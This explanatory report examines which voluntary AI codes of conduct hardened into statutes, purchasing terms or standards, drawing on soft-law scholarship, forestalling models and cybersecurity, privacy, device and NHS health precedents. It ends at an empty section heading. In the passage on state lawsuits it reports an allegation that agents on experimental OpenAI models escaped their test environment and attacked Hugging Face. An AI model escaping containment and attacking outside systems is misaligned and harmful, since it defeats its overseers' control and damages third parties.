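# Which voluntary AI codes of conduct became binding, and why

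## What a voluntary AI code is, and when it counts as binding

A voluntary AI code is a published set of commitments or principles on artificial intelligence that no law requires anyone to follow when it first appears. Codes range from a page of principles about fairness and transparency to detailed guidance on how a developer should test a model, the trained system underneath a product such as a chatbot. Governments, regulators, companies and standards bodies have issued hundreds of them, nearly all since 2015. A few have turned into statutes, purchasing terms or mandatory standards, while others have stayed voluntary or disappeared. The record of older industries suggests seven conditions that might explain the difference, but applying them to AI codes first requires a fixed definition of "binding".

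Lawyers treat voluntary codes as a form of soft law. Gary Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for instruments that "set substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government", including private standards, professional guidelines, certification programmes and codes of conduct. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that agencies and courts can enforce with penalties. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) explains that officials can draft soft law quickly and revise it easily, while hard law lasts but takes so long to pass that the technology may have changed in the meantime.

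Some voluntary AI codes are written by companies for themselves, such as Google's AI principles, but governments and international bodies write them too. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* lists the 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It also lists ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Regulators also issue guidance for the firms they oversee.

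Officials often choose soft law because they are not ready to regulate. In a Carnegie Council podcast, *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Marchant recalled a closed meeting of US federal agencies on nanotechnology about fifteen years earlier. Every agency there expected to rely on soft law for about a decade, because regulation first required agreed definitions and measurement methods.

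### One sentence, six outcomes

If a company posts "we will test our models before release" on its website, that statement could have any of six outcomes several years later.

| Outcome | What the sentence has become | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding in law | A statute: "A developer shall test each model before release", with a fine for failure | A regulator or prosecutor, and injured people where the statute lets them sue |
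| Condition of purchase | A contract term: "The supplier warrants that it tested the model before delivery" | The buyer, who can reject the bid, withhold payment or end the contract |
| Recognised compliance route | A testing standard cited in law as one way to meet a general duty of safety | A regulator or court enforces the duty; no one can enforce the standard alone |
| Supervisory expectation | A line in a bank regulator's guidance: examiners will ask to see test records | The supervisor, through examinations and its general powers over the bank |
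| Still voluntary | The original sentence, still on the website | No one can compel the testing; a consumer authority can act if the promise deceives |
| Lapsed or revoked | A deleted page, an expired pledge or a cancelled order | No one |

A statute applies to every developer in its scope, including those that never agreed to the voluntary code and those that lobbied against the law, whereas a contract term applies only to sellers that want the contract. Those sellers may make up a large part of the market when the buyer is a national government. Liu traces how a US cybersecurity framework became mandatory for federal agencies and then reached their contractors, while private operators of critical infrastructure can still ignore it.

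Under the recognised compliance route, the least intuitive of the six, the code stays optional but ignoring it puts a company at a legal disadvantage. The law requires the developer to make its models safe and accepts the testing standard as one way of showing that it did. A developer that follows the standard is presumed to have complied. Another developer may use a different method, but must persuade the regulator that it was good enough. Some US states use a variant. Liu notes that in Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, a company that followed a recognised security framework has a defence when customers sue over a data breach.

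A supervisory expectation relies on the general powers that supervisors already hold over banks. A bank with no records of AI testing has broken no rule about testing AI, but its examiner can use those powers to record a weakness in risk management and press for a remedy. Compliance staff may see little practical difference from a binding rule, but the guidance remains soft law.

A code can be a contract term for government suppliers while remaining only a promise for everyone else. It can also stop being binding. Several US federal frameworks took effect through executive orders and budget-office memos, which are "easily canceled with a signature", in Liu's words.

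### When a broken promise is deception

Consumer law forbids misleading customers, so a company can be taken to court for breaking a promise that no law required it to make. A company that posts "we will test our models before release" and then releases an untested model may have misled its customers.

In the United States the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) gives the agency's standard for deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The invented sentence easily meets part of this standard, because a website post is a representation. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency expects companies that sell access to models to keep commitments to customers "regardless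 of how or where the commitment was made". Whether the sentence was false depends on the test records. Materiality is the weak point, because it depends on whether the promise would have affected a customer's decision, and a defence lawyer would argue that few people choose a chatbot for its maker's laboratory procedures.

Seven AI companies made pledges at the White House in July 2023, and press coverage emphasized that these were voluntary. Four days later, a legal commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them and that state authorities had nearly identical powers. It conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies some leeway, but considered the pledge of internal and external testing specific enough to act on immediately. As precedent, it cited the many cases the FTC had brought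 against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two voluntary privacy programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States.

Another precedent, Google's 2012 settlement with the FTC, is weaker than it looks. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser, and the FTC pointed out that Google had advertised its membership of an industry group with a self-regulatory code. But the penalty was for breaking an earlier settlement with the agency, and breaching the code alone would not have led to that fine.

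The FTC's AI cases so far concern a different sort of claim. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the agency, lists the cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, which all concerned what a product could do and how well it worked. In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI and deception, but it targets companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological ends.

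State attorneys general have gone further and sued OpenAI over its statements about safety. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accused the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental testing, then failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The complaint rests on California's unfair-competition statute and on public nuisance, so the state could win without a ruling on broken promises. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.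 These are accusations, and the California case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026.

European law has a rule made for codes. Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a trader misleads consumers by breaking a code it has undertaken to follow if three things hold:

- the commitment is firm and not merely aspirational, and someone can verify it;
- the trader tells customers that the code binds it;
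- the breach is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Falsely claiming to have signed a code is simpler to punish because the European Union lists it among practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Britain has kept the prohibition on breaching codes since leaving the EU, and the government's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), places that prohibition in section 226 of a 2024 consumer act.

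The wording of the promise therefore matters. "We aspire to test our models" would fail the European rule. "We will test our models before release" is firm, but a court would want to know which tests. "We will test every model for the following ten hazards and publish the results" would pass much more easily. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep its code vague.

Even after a successful prosecution, the code would stay in the "still voluntary" row. The company has a legal duty to be truthful, which it can meet either by testing its models or by removing the claim that it does. A competitor that made no such promise doesn't have to do either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, observes that AI laboratories design and unilaterally revise their own commitments and define the risks these address. Deception law does little to prevent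 this if the company is open about the changes.

### The test for hardening

A voluntary code hardens when its content becomes enforceable against someone. Suppose that three years after the invented company's post, a legislature requires all developers to test models before release. The order of events does not establish that the code hardened, because the legislators may have borrowed from medicines law, which has long required testing before sale, or reacted to an accident. The influence may even run the other way, with a planned law prompting the code. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, speaking alongside Marchant to the Carnegie Council, said that governments sometimes issue soft law to let people know that hard law is coming.

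Showing that a code became binding requires evidence, in the binding text or its drafting history, that the rule took its content from the code. A recital that names the code would be enough, as would a definition copied word for word or a sponsor's statement. Similarity between a rule and a code is weak evidence, because codes resemble one another. Gutierrez and Marchant found some general statement about transparency in 43 percent of the programmes they collected, so a law that requires transparency could have come from almost any of those. Pasqua writes that the transparency and accountability requirements of the EU's AI Act can be traced to ethics guidelines from 2019. That claim needs support from the drafting record, even if it sounds plausible.

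To be binding, a code must also have a legal consequence, meaning that someone who ignores it could lose money, a contract, a licence or a defence in court. A lot of official text on AI has no such consequence. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer and found that only 22 percent of provisions were in binding law. Almost every body responsible for evaluating AI systems lacked the power to act on its findings.

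Finally, the rule must be in force as of December 2026. Legislatures repeal statutes, courts strike them down and new presidents revoke their predecessors' orders. A legislature can also pass a rule and postpone its start, and no one can breach the rule until it takes effect.

A code counts as binding if and only if it meets all of these conditions. A law with no link to the code is a separate event, and the code is still voluntary. Supervisory expectations narrowly fail the condition on legal consequences.

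Looking only at codes that became law creates a different error. If governments helped write eight of ten such codes, but also eighty of a hundred codes that went nowhere, their help doesn't explain why the ten became law. The sample therefore has to include the failures, as well as codes that were never meant to become law. Video-game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to keep the US Congress from imposing a system. This is a case of forestalling, where voluntary action removes the pressure for legislation, so the publishers would count a code that stayed voluntary as a success.

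### The inventory of 634 programmes

The best count of the whole field, including failed programmes, is several years old. Gutierrez and Marchant led a team at Arizona State University that searched for every AI soft-law programme it could find. To be included, a programme had to fit the definition of soft law, deal with the governance of an AI method or application, and have appeared by 31 December 2019, according to the team's notes, *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*. The team found 634 programmes. The earliest dated from 2001, and about 90 percent came from 2017 to 2019, according to Gutierrez and Marchant's Brookings article, *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

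Governments alone created 36 percent of the programmes, more than any other type of author. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21 percent. The team's article, *Soft law 2.0*, shows that the pattern varied by region. In Europe, governments acting alone led 51 percent of programmes and companies acting alone led about 1 percent. In the United States, the shares were 24 and 23 percent.

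About 30 percent of the programmes mentioned some means of enforcement or implementation. This measure is generous because it counts staff training, internal committees and a dedicated budget as well as outside checks, and because a mention in a document doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

Only 23 of the 634 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct. More than half, 344, were recommendations or strategies, and another 158 were sets of principles. Many national strategies contain no commitment that a company could break, so they shouldn't be expected to become binding. The team searched mainly in English and used machine translation for what it found in other languages, so the collection probably undercounts Asia in particular. It also ends before the general-purpose chatbots and the codes that followed them. By mid-2021 Gutierrez already thought there might be 200 more.

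The inventory is still useful as a historical baseline. Governments wrote about a third of the codes in it, so if they also wrote about a third of the codes that became binding, government authorship made no visible difference. The inventory does not give the rate at which codes become binding, because it recorded programmes as they stood at publication and did not follow them afterwards.

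## What codes in other industries suggest about AI

The Arizona State inventory cannot show why a few AI codes later became law, but other fields have a longer record. Legal scholars have studied how non-binding agreements between countries turn into treaties, economists have studied why chemical companies cut pollution that no law forbids, and governments have tried to turn voluntary codes on privacy and cybersecurity into binding rules. The findings conflict on whether widespread adoption of a voluntary code makes a law more likely. When most of an industry follows the code, a law is easier to pass because few companies would have to change anything, but it also seems less necessary.

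### Why governments start with soft law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) sets out the most widely used account of hard and soft law, treating them as two ends of a scale with three dimensions. Obligation is whether a text binds the parties, precision is how clearly it states what they must do, and delegation is whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and enforce it. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts the same scale.

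The invented promise from the previous section, "we will test our models before release", is soft on all three. Suppose a legislature then requires "appropriate testing" by statute but gives no one the job of checking. The duty is now binding, but a company could do almost anything and claim to have complied. A code can therefore become law and still have little effect.

Abbott and Snidal argued that governments choose soft law when agreement is hard to reach because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically charged, or some parties would gain much more than others. Soft law also lets companies and campaign groups take part directly. Its defenders add that governments can promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. This complicates predictions about which codes will become binding, because signatories may be least willing to accept their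 most ambitious promises as law.

Some soft law is a deliberate step towards a treaty, but Abbott and Snidal thought that "often it is preferable on its own terms". They described three routes to deeper cooperation: countries can sign a general treaty and add detail later, a few countries can sign a demanding treaty and let others join, or countries can begin with a non-binding text and make it binding. David Trubek and his co-authors, whose work Shaffer and Pollack summarise, expected non-binding texts to become binding once uncertainty had fallen and the parties were closer to consensus. The US agencies that Marchant saw putting off nanotechnology rules fit that expectation well.

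Shaffer and Pollack object that most of this scholarship assumes the parties want roughly the same thing. When powerful states agree, soft law tends to develop into hard law or fill in its details. When they disagree over who should bear the costs, each side takes its preferred rules to whichever international body favours it, and governments that dislike a binding rule promote a non-binding text to undermine it. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Their theory concerns states, but a company facing a strict bill can similarly promote a milder code as the sensible alternative.

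### How a voluntary promise can prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models that strategy, a form of forestalling. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If they do, firms lobby against them and the political process produces a rule. Firms can predict how consumers will respond, so they take this into account when deciding how much to cut.

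A simplified example with invented numbers shows how voluntary action by firms can prevent a law. Suppose a law is worth 100 to its advocates, lobbying for it costs them 30, and they succeed half the time. The expected benefit of lobbying is 50, so they lobby. If firms voluntarily deliver 45 of the 100, a law would add only 55, which is worth 27.5 in expectation. That is less than the cost of lobbying, so the advocates don't lobby and no law passes.

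Both sides are better off than if they had fought. The advocates get 45 for certain, whereas lobbying would have left them with an expected 20 after costs. If the full law would cost the firms 100 and partial compliance costs proportionately less, the firms pay 45 instead of an expected 50. They could have offered less, since anything above 40 would have stopped the advocates from lobbying.

The result depends heavily on the cost of lobbying:

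| Cost of lobbying | Offer needed to prevent lobbying | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | Advocates would not lobby anyway, so firms volunteer nothing |
| 30 | Just over 40 | Firms volunteer, and no law comes |
| 10 | Just over 80 | The offer costs more than the expected 50 from a fight, so firms volunteer nothing and advocates lobby |

With these numbers, firms volunteer only when lobbying costs between 25 and 50. Maxwell and colleagues found the same pattern in the full model: firms do not volunteer when advocates are too weak to organise or when they can organise cheaply. They concluded that government funding for consumer groups could backfire, because firms might abandon voluntary efforts that had left both sides better off. They also found that firms can forestall a law in more circumstances when they coordinate, and suggested that competition authorities should allow such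 coordination.

In the model, firms cannot reverse their voluntary effort once they have chosen it, as when a factory installs cleaner equipment. An AI developer, however, can withdraw a safety pledge by editing a web page. If advocates expect companies to keep a pledge only 60 percent of the time, an offer of 45 is worth 27 to them. A law would then add 73, or 36.5 in expectation, which exceeds the cost of lobbying. A revocable pledge is therefore a weaker defence against legislation than a physical change, at least if advocates recognise that companies may not keep it.

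Companies that refuse to join weaken the defence in the same way. If signatories make only two-thirds of the industry's products, the offer of 45 delivers only 30, and a law that would add another 70 is again worth lobbying for.

Experiments support this part of the model. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, government officials and environmental activists (recruited with help from Audubon, a bird-conservation group) responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Activists and officials reacted like voters even though they know more about the subject and have more influence over it. But these experiments measured people's reactions to a programme,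 so they cannot show how a lobbying campaign lasting several years would end.

The evidence from actual pollution is suggestive but less clear. Maxwell and colleagues studied seventeen toxic chemicals that US law did not restrict, and whose total emissions fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found lower emissions in states with more members, after adjusting for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. However, companies had to start publishing their toxic releases in 1987, and some may have cut emissions because the figures embarrassed them. The economists think publication made regulation more likely, which would fit their theory, but it is hard to separate the two explanations with these data.

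Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008) studied the same kind of threat in Europe. Under what political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy", an industry regulates itself because the government will legislate if it does not. The threat must be credible, but that is not always enough. Meyer examined intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of means such as lorry, train and ship. The European Commission's threat to legislate looked very credible, and public authorities had an unusual degree of control over the private rule-making. The industry still did not regulate itself in the way the theory predicted.

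Forestalling can also be temporary. Lyon, one of the model's creators, later argued that the public is unlikely to lose from forestalling, because advocates who accept a voluntary programme save their resources and can lobby later if it disappoints them. In another economic model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which includes boycotts as well as laws, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay could matter more in AI than in pollution control, because a rule written for this year's AI models may cover little of what companies sell by the time it passes.

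### When leading firms want their rivals bound

"Green Firms Bearing Gifts" (Lyon, 2003), an article in the US policy magazine *Regulation*, compares two cases from the chemical industry in which voluntary action had opposite effects.

In December 1984, gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey by the US industry's trade association found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as much as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power firms. The association created Responsible Care, a programme of codes on health, safety and the environment, and required every member to join. According to Lyon, its main aims were to regain public trust and forestall government intervention.

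In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme on pollution. They found no evidence that members improved faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They attributed this to the lack of penalties for members that did nothing. The programme's political success is also doubtful. Congress had already passed a chemical disclosure law in 1986, and it added accident-prevention requirements to the Clean Air Act in 1990. Responsible Care may have prevented something stricter, but there is no way to know what Congress would otherwise have passed.

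DuPont used voluntary action to encourage a law. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired decades earlier and profit margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 1999. After new evidence of ozone damage in March 1988, DuPont offered to stop production by 1999 and accelerated its research into substitutes. In June 1990 governments tightened the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained the most because it was ahead of its rivals in making substitutes.

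Lyon argues that DuPont's offer worked as a signal. Regulators rarely know what a rule will cost, and companies have reason to exaggerate the cost. A company that volunteers to meet a target shows that the target is affordable, which is more persuasive than lobbying. He warns that such a signal can mislead governments, because a regulator who favours a domestic company might adopt a standard that harms that company's competitors and does little for the environment.

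He distinguishes industries that act together, usually to avoid regulation, from individual companies that act early, often to gain from it. By 2003 some energy-intensive companies had begun to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while others in the same industries opposed any action. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had already cut its emissions by 22.5 percent, testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation and wanted the law to give credit for past reductions.

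Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled why a careful AI developer might want its rivals to be bound by a code. Two teams race for a large prize. A team that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If skipping safety work makes a team 50 percent faster and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, both teams would do better if both were careful, but competition pushes them towards skipping it. A careful team therefore gains if something binds its rival.

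Han and colleagues modelled an arrangement between a pledge and a law, in which teams may promise each other to be careful and only those that break the promise are penalised. This arrangement produced more safety in the conflict range than punishment alone, without penalising risk-taking where the danger was low. The result comes from theory and simulation, with no data from real companies. It also assumes that the other party can see a breach, which is difficult when the promise concerns tests inside a private laboratory.

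Whether a voluntary code forestalls a law or hardens into one depends largely on what the proposed law would add. In the earlier example, firms with two-thirds of the market deliver 30 through voluntary effort. A strict law would add 70, but lobbying for it costs the advocates 30 and has a half chance of success, so they expect a net gain of 5. A law requiring every firm to follow the existing code would add only 15. However, the firms that already comply might support it, because it would cost them nothing and bind their competitors. If their support cuts the advocates' lobbying cost to 5 and raises the chance of success to 80 percent, the advocates expect a net gain of 7, so they do better by backing the weaker law.

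A voluntary code can become binding and also prevent stricter regulation, if governments enact the code instead. This is a reason to compare each binding rule with the proposals it displaced as well as with the code it came from.

### Three codes that governments tried to harden

The US cybersecurity framework became mandatory within the federal government without a new law requiring it. In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, to write voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. Congress confirmed the agency's role that year but kept the framework explicitly voluntary.

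According to Liu, the next steps relied on existing oversight. A federal information-security law already made each agency's chief information officer responsible for security and required its inspector general to audit that security every year. In 2016, a year before agencies had to use the framework, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganized the audit questions around its five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report on their risks and their plans for adopting it. The budget office could question or cut the technology spending of agencies that did poorly.

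NIST's cybersecurity framework became mandatory for agencies and stayed voluntary for most others. Government contracts made it a condition of purchase for contractors, and data-breach laws in some states recognise it as a way to comply. Liu credits federal audits and budgets for the private sector's adoption of the framework but gives no figures, and companies may also have adopted it because it was useful. NIST later wrote a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

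The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was meant to become law but never did. In 2012 the Obama administration published seven rights that consumers should have over their personal data. It wanted companies and consumer groups to turn them into voluntary codes of conduct, and Obama promised to "work with Congress to put them into law". In 2015 the administration released a draft bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the rights. Industry said the bill would obstruct innovation, while privacy advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress introduced it.

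Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The executive branch controls federal agencies and buys from contractors, but it did not fund Google's technology budget and was not Facebook's customer. A privacy rule for the whole economy needed Congress, which was divided on the subject. This explains why the administration had no easy alternative to legislation, but not why the legislation failed. The draft had lost the support of both the companies it would regulate and the advocates it should have attracted. In the forestalling model, a bill that overrides stronger state laws may be worse for advocates than no bill, so they have no reason to lobby for it.

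Britain did pass a law in similar circumstances. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, by trying common factory-set passwords, and its operators used the devices to knock major websites offline. In October 2018 the British government published the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, with thirteen guidelines for makers of connected devices. HP and Centrica Hive, which sold smart-home products, were the first companies to sign up. Ministers had already warned that they would legislate if the market did not improve.

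In 2019 the government consulted on making the code's top three guidelines compulsory, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. Since April 2024, manufacturers selling in Britain have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long a product will receive security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A manufacturer can show compliance by meeting the relevant parts of EN 303 645, a technical standard that the European standards body ETSI developed from the code in 2020.

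The link between code and law is well documented here, but ten of the code's thirteen guidelines stayed voluntary. The third guideline recommended that companies keep software updated, while the law requires them only to say how long they will do so. A company can therefore comply by announcing a short period.

### Seven conditions

Together, the theories and precedents suggest seven conditions that could make a code more likely to harden:

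- A public body already has power over the firms. The White House budget office could make agencies use the cybersecurity framework without asking Congress for anything.
- There is a credible threat of law or a pending bill. A threat gives firms a reason to write a code, and a bill gives legislators somewhere to put it.
- The wording is precise enough to check. An inspector can establish whether a camera has a default password, but not whether a company respects its customers.
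- Leading firms already comply and want their rivals bound, as DuPont did.
- A public harm has occurred that people connect with the subject of the code.
- There is political continuity. The government that wrote the code stays in power long enough to enact it, or its successor keeps it.
- The government is a large buyer, so it can put the code into contracts.

The three precedents meet these conditions to very different degrees:

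| Condition | US cybersecurity framework | US privacy bill of rights | UK device code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing power | Yes, over agencies | Partly: the FTC could punish deceptive or unfair practices | No: the 2022 Act created the power |
| Threat or bill | Not needed for agencies | Weak: a draft without a sponsor | Yes: ministers threatened a law |
| Precise wording | Partly: auditors supplied the detail | No: broad rights | Yes, for the guidelines that became law |
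| Leading firms want rivals bound | No clear evidence | No: industry opposed the draft | A few early signatories, motives unclear |
| Public harm | Yes: major data breaches | No single event | Yes: Mirai |
| Political continuity | Yes: a new president kept it | No: the other party controlled Congress | Yes: one party governed throughout |
| Large buyer | Yes | No | No |

Precise wording, public harm and political continuity are at least partly present in both successes and missing from the failure. Three cases that also differ in country and subject are far too few to show that these conditions matter most. They do show that government purchasing is not essential, since Britain regulated consumer devices without being an important customer for them. Its government had a parliamentary majority and could pass a law. The US cybersecurity framework did not need a law, because the people who had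 to follow it worked for the government. Buying power may matter most where legislation is difficult, which would make it particularly important for AI codes in the United States.

Several of the conditions can also keep a code from becoming binding. A credible threat can produce a law, or a voluntary programme that removes the need for one. The Bhopal disaster led to both new legislation and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Compliance by leading firms helps a bill if those firms want their competitors bound, but it helps defeat the bill if the whole industry has joined and can argue that the problem is solved. A company's record of following a code does not show whether it wants the code to become law, so the evidence for this condition has to include what the firms asked legislators to do.

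The table includes only enforcement powers that regulators held before a code became law. It therefore leaves out the British product-safety regulator's power to fine device makers, which came from the Act itself. Counting powers like this would make the condition true of almost every code that became law, since legislators usually appoint someone to enforce what they pass.

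## Health care codes, from 2018

Governments already have power over health care firms, which is one of the seven conditions. They decide which medical devices companies may sell, pay for much of the treatment, and in England own most of the hospitals. If this power were enough, voluntary AI codes should have become binding sooner in health care than elsewhere. One set of English criteria did become a condition of purchase, though its link to an earlier code is weaker than it looks. The American health codes stayed voluntary, and the binding US rule on medical algorithms came from regulators who had proposed it months before hospitals and insurers made their pledge.

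### The NHS code and the form that buyers check

In September 2018 a British health minister, Lord O'Shaughnessy, announced a code of conduct for companies that supply AI and other data-driven technology to the National Health Service (NHS). The UK government's *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* says the code "encourages" companies to meet its principles, and nothing obliged them to. A revised version with ten principles followed in February 2019. Digital Health's *Ten principles of NHS AI code of conduct published* (2019) reported that the health department expected technology companies to follow the principles.

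Two years later the NHS introduced the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a form that manufacturers fill in and NHS buyers check before purchase. The NHS's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria for Health and Social Care (DTAC)* (2021) presents the criteria as the new national baseline for digital products entering the health service. No statute requires a company to complete the form, but NHS England, which oversees the health service, tells developers in *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* that a product has to meet the standards if they want the NHS to use it. Victoria McCarron of the law firm Burges Salmon describes the form in *New NHS Digital Technology Assessment Criteria* as a widely used baseline in NHS procurement.

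Comparing the ten principles with the form shows which of them a buyer can now reject a product over:

| Principle in the 2019 code | Counterpart in the assessment criteria |
|---|---|
| Use data lawfully, and be fair and open about it | Data protection (assessed) |
| Make security part of the design | Technical security (assessed) |
| Use open standards | Interoperability (assessed) |
| Understand users and their needs | Usability and accessibility (assessed) |
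| Define the outcome; show effectiveness and value for money | A "value proposition" section in the 2021 form, which buyers did not assess |
| Explain the algorithm and its validation; state the limits of the data | No section |
| Define the commercial strategy | No section |

The principles specific to AI carried over least into the assessment. A company selling software that predicts sepsis must document its security and its handling of patient data, but none of the five assessed areas is about how the company trained or validated the algorithm. Clinical safety, the fifth area, may cover some of this because a wrong prediction is a clinical hazard, but it has no direct counterpart in the code. A product that counts as a medical device also needs separate approval.

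The manufacturer answers the questions again for each version of a product and attaches documents such as a data protection impact assessment. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* sets out who should judge the answers for the buyer. For example, a chief clinical information officer might be accountable for the clinical safety section, with a clinical safety officer as the expert. Hospitals should run the same assessment when they trial a product, and software they build themselves must meet the same standards.

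Software sold for general purposes falls outside the criteria even when hospitals use it. NHS England gives human resources and finance systems as examples, but a general chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser might be excluded too.

In February 2026 NHS England issued a new form with a quarter fewer questions and told buyers to retire the old one by 6 April. It cut questions that overlapped with medical device law and other NHS checks, and dropped a requirement that the clinical safety officer named in the form take NHS training. techUK's *Event roundup* (2026) reports that officials told suppliers at a briefing that the new version would be simpler and more predictable. Every buyer still has to make its own assessment, because NHS England does not endorse any outside certificate. NHS England is exploring a national certification scheme and a shared store of completed forms.

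The criteria are therefore a condition of purchase, but it is harder to show that the code became one. NHS England's guidance for buyers and suppliers does not mention the code, and the introduction to the 2021 form attributes its content to legislation and good practice in general. Much of that content was already compulsory because the form's standards are based on laws and policies that bind care providers. Data protection law, for instance, would have led to a data protection section even without the code.

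The code probably had some influence on the NHS purchasing form, since the health department and the health service it oversees produced the two documents less than three years apart. But the closest matches are on subjects that almost every technology code covers. Unless the drafting record names the code, it is fair to conclude that the NHS based the form on existing law and standards, and that the code's distinctive demands about algorithms stayed voluntary.

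### Good Machine Learning Practice and the device statute

Device regulators took a different route, in which one piece of guidance led to another. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice for medical devices. A few are precise enough to check. Under the fourth, training data should be independent of test data, so that developers do not test a model on cases used to train it. Others are broader. Under the seventh, developers should consider how well the clinician and the model perform together.

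The same three regulators have extended the principles twice:

- In October 2023 they published five principles on planning changes to a device in advance, which build on the tenth of the original principles, about monitoring models in use and managing the risks of retraining them.
- In June 2024 they published principles on transparency, which build on the seventh and the ninth, about giving users clear information.

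In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators align their rules, issued its own version of the ten.

The later health care texts cite the earlier one, so the link between them is strongly documented. But all of these texts are guidance. The FDA labels its guidance documents as non-binding recommendations, and a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law.

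In practice, manufacturers have good reason to follow the principles. A company cannot sell most higher-risk devices in the United States until the FDA authorises them, and the agency can ask for more evidence first. A developer that tested a model on the data used to train it would struggle to show that the device works. The principles therefore belong in the supervisory expectation row of the scale, while the legal duty to show that a device is safe and effective comes from older law.

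A 2022 US statute appears at first to have turned one of these principles into law. A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before making a significant change to an authorised device, which is awkward for machine learning because developers often want to retrain a model as new data arrive. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main federal law on drugs and devices. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes and, once the FDA has approved the plan, make those changes without a new application.

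For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures on X-rays might state in its plan that it will retrain the model on images from new makes of scanner and release the update only if the model still finds at least 95 percent of fractures. The company can release the retrained model if it passes, but has to apply to the FDA again if it wants the software to detect tumours as well.

The section's subject overlaps with the tenth principle, but the history does not show that the principle became binding law. The FDA proposed pre-approved changes in a discussion paper in April 2019, two and a half years before the ten principles appeared. That paper also discussed good machine learning practices, so the principles and the statute can both be traced to it, and neither needs to have come from the other. The section applies to devices of every kind and does not mention machine learning.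 It also gives companies a permission, whereas the tenth principle describes something they ought to do.

The law's influence on the guidance is easier to see after 2022. The regulators' 2023 principles on planned changes came out ten months after the statute. In December 2024 the FDA finished guidance on plans for changing AI devices. Under that guidance, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their effects.

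### The US pledge and the algorithm rule

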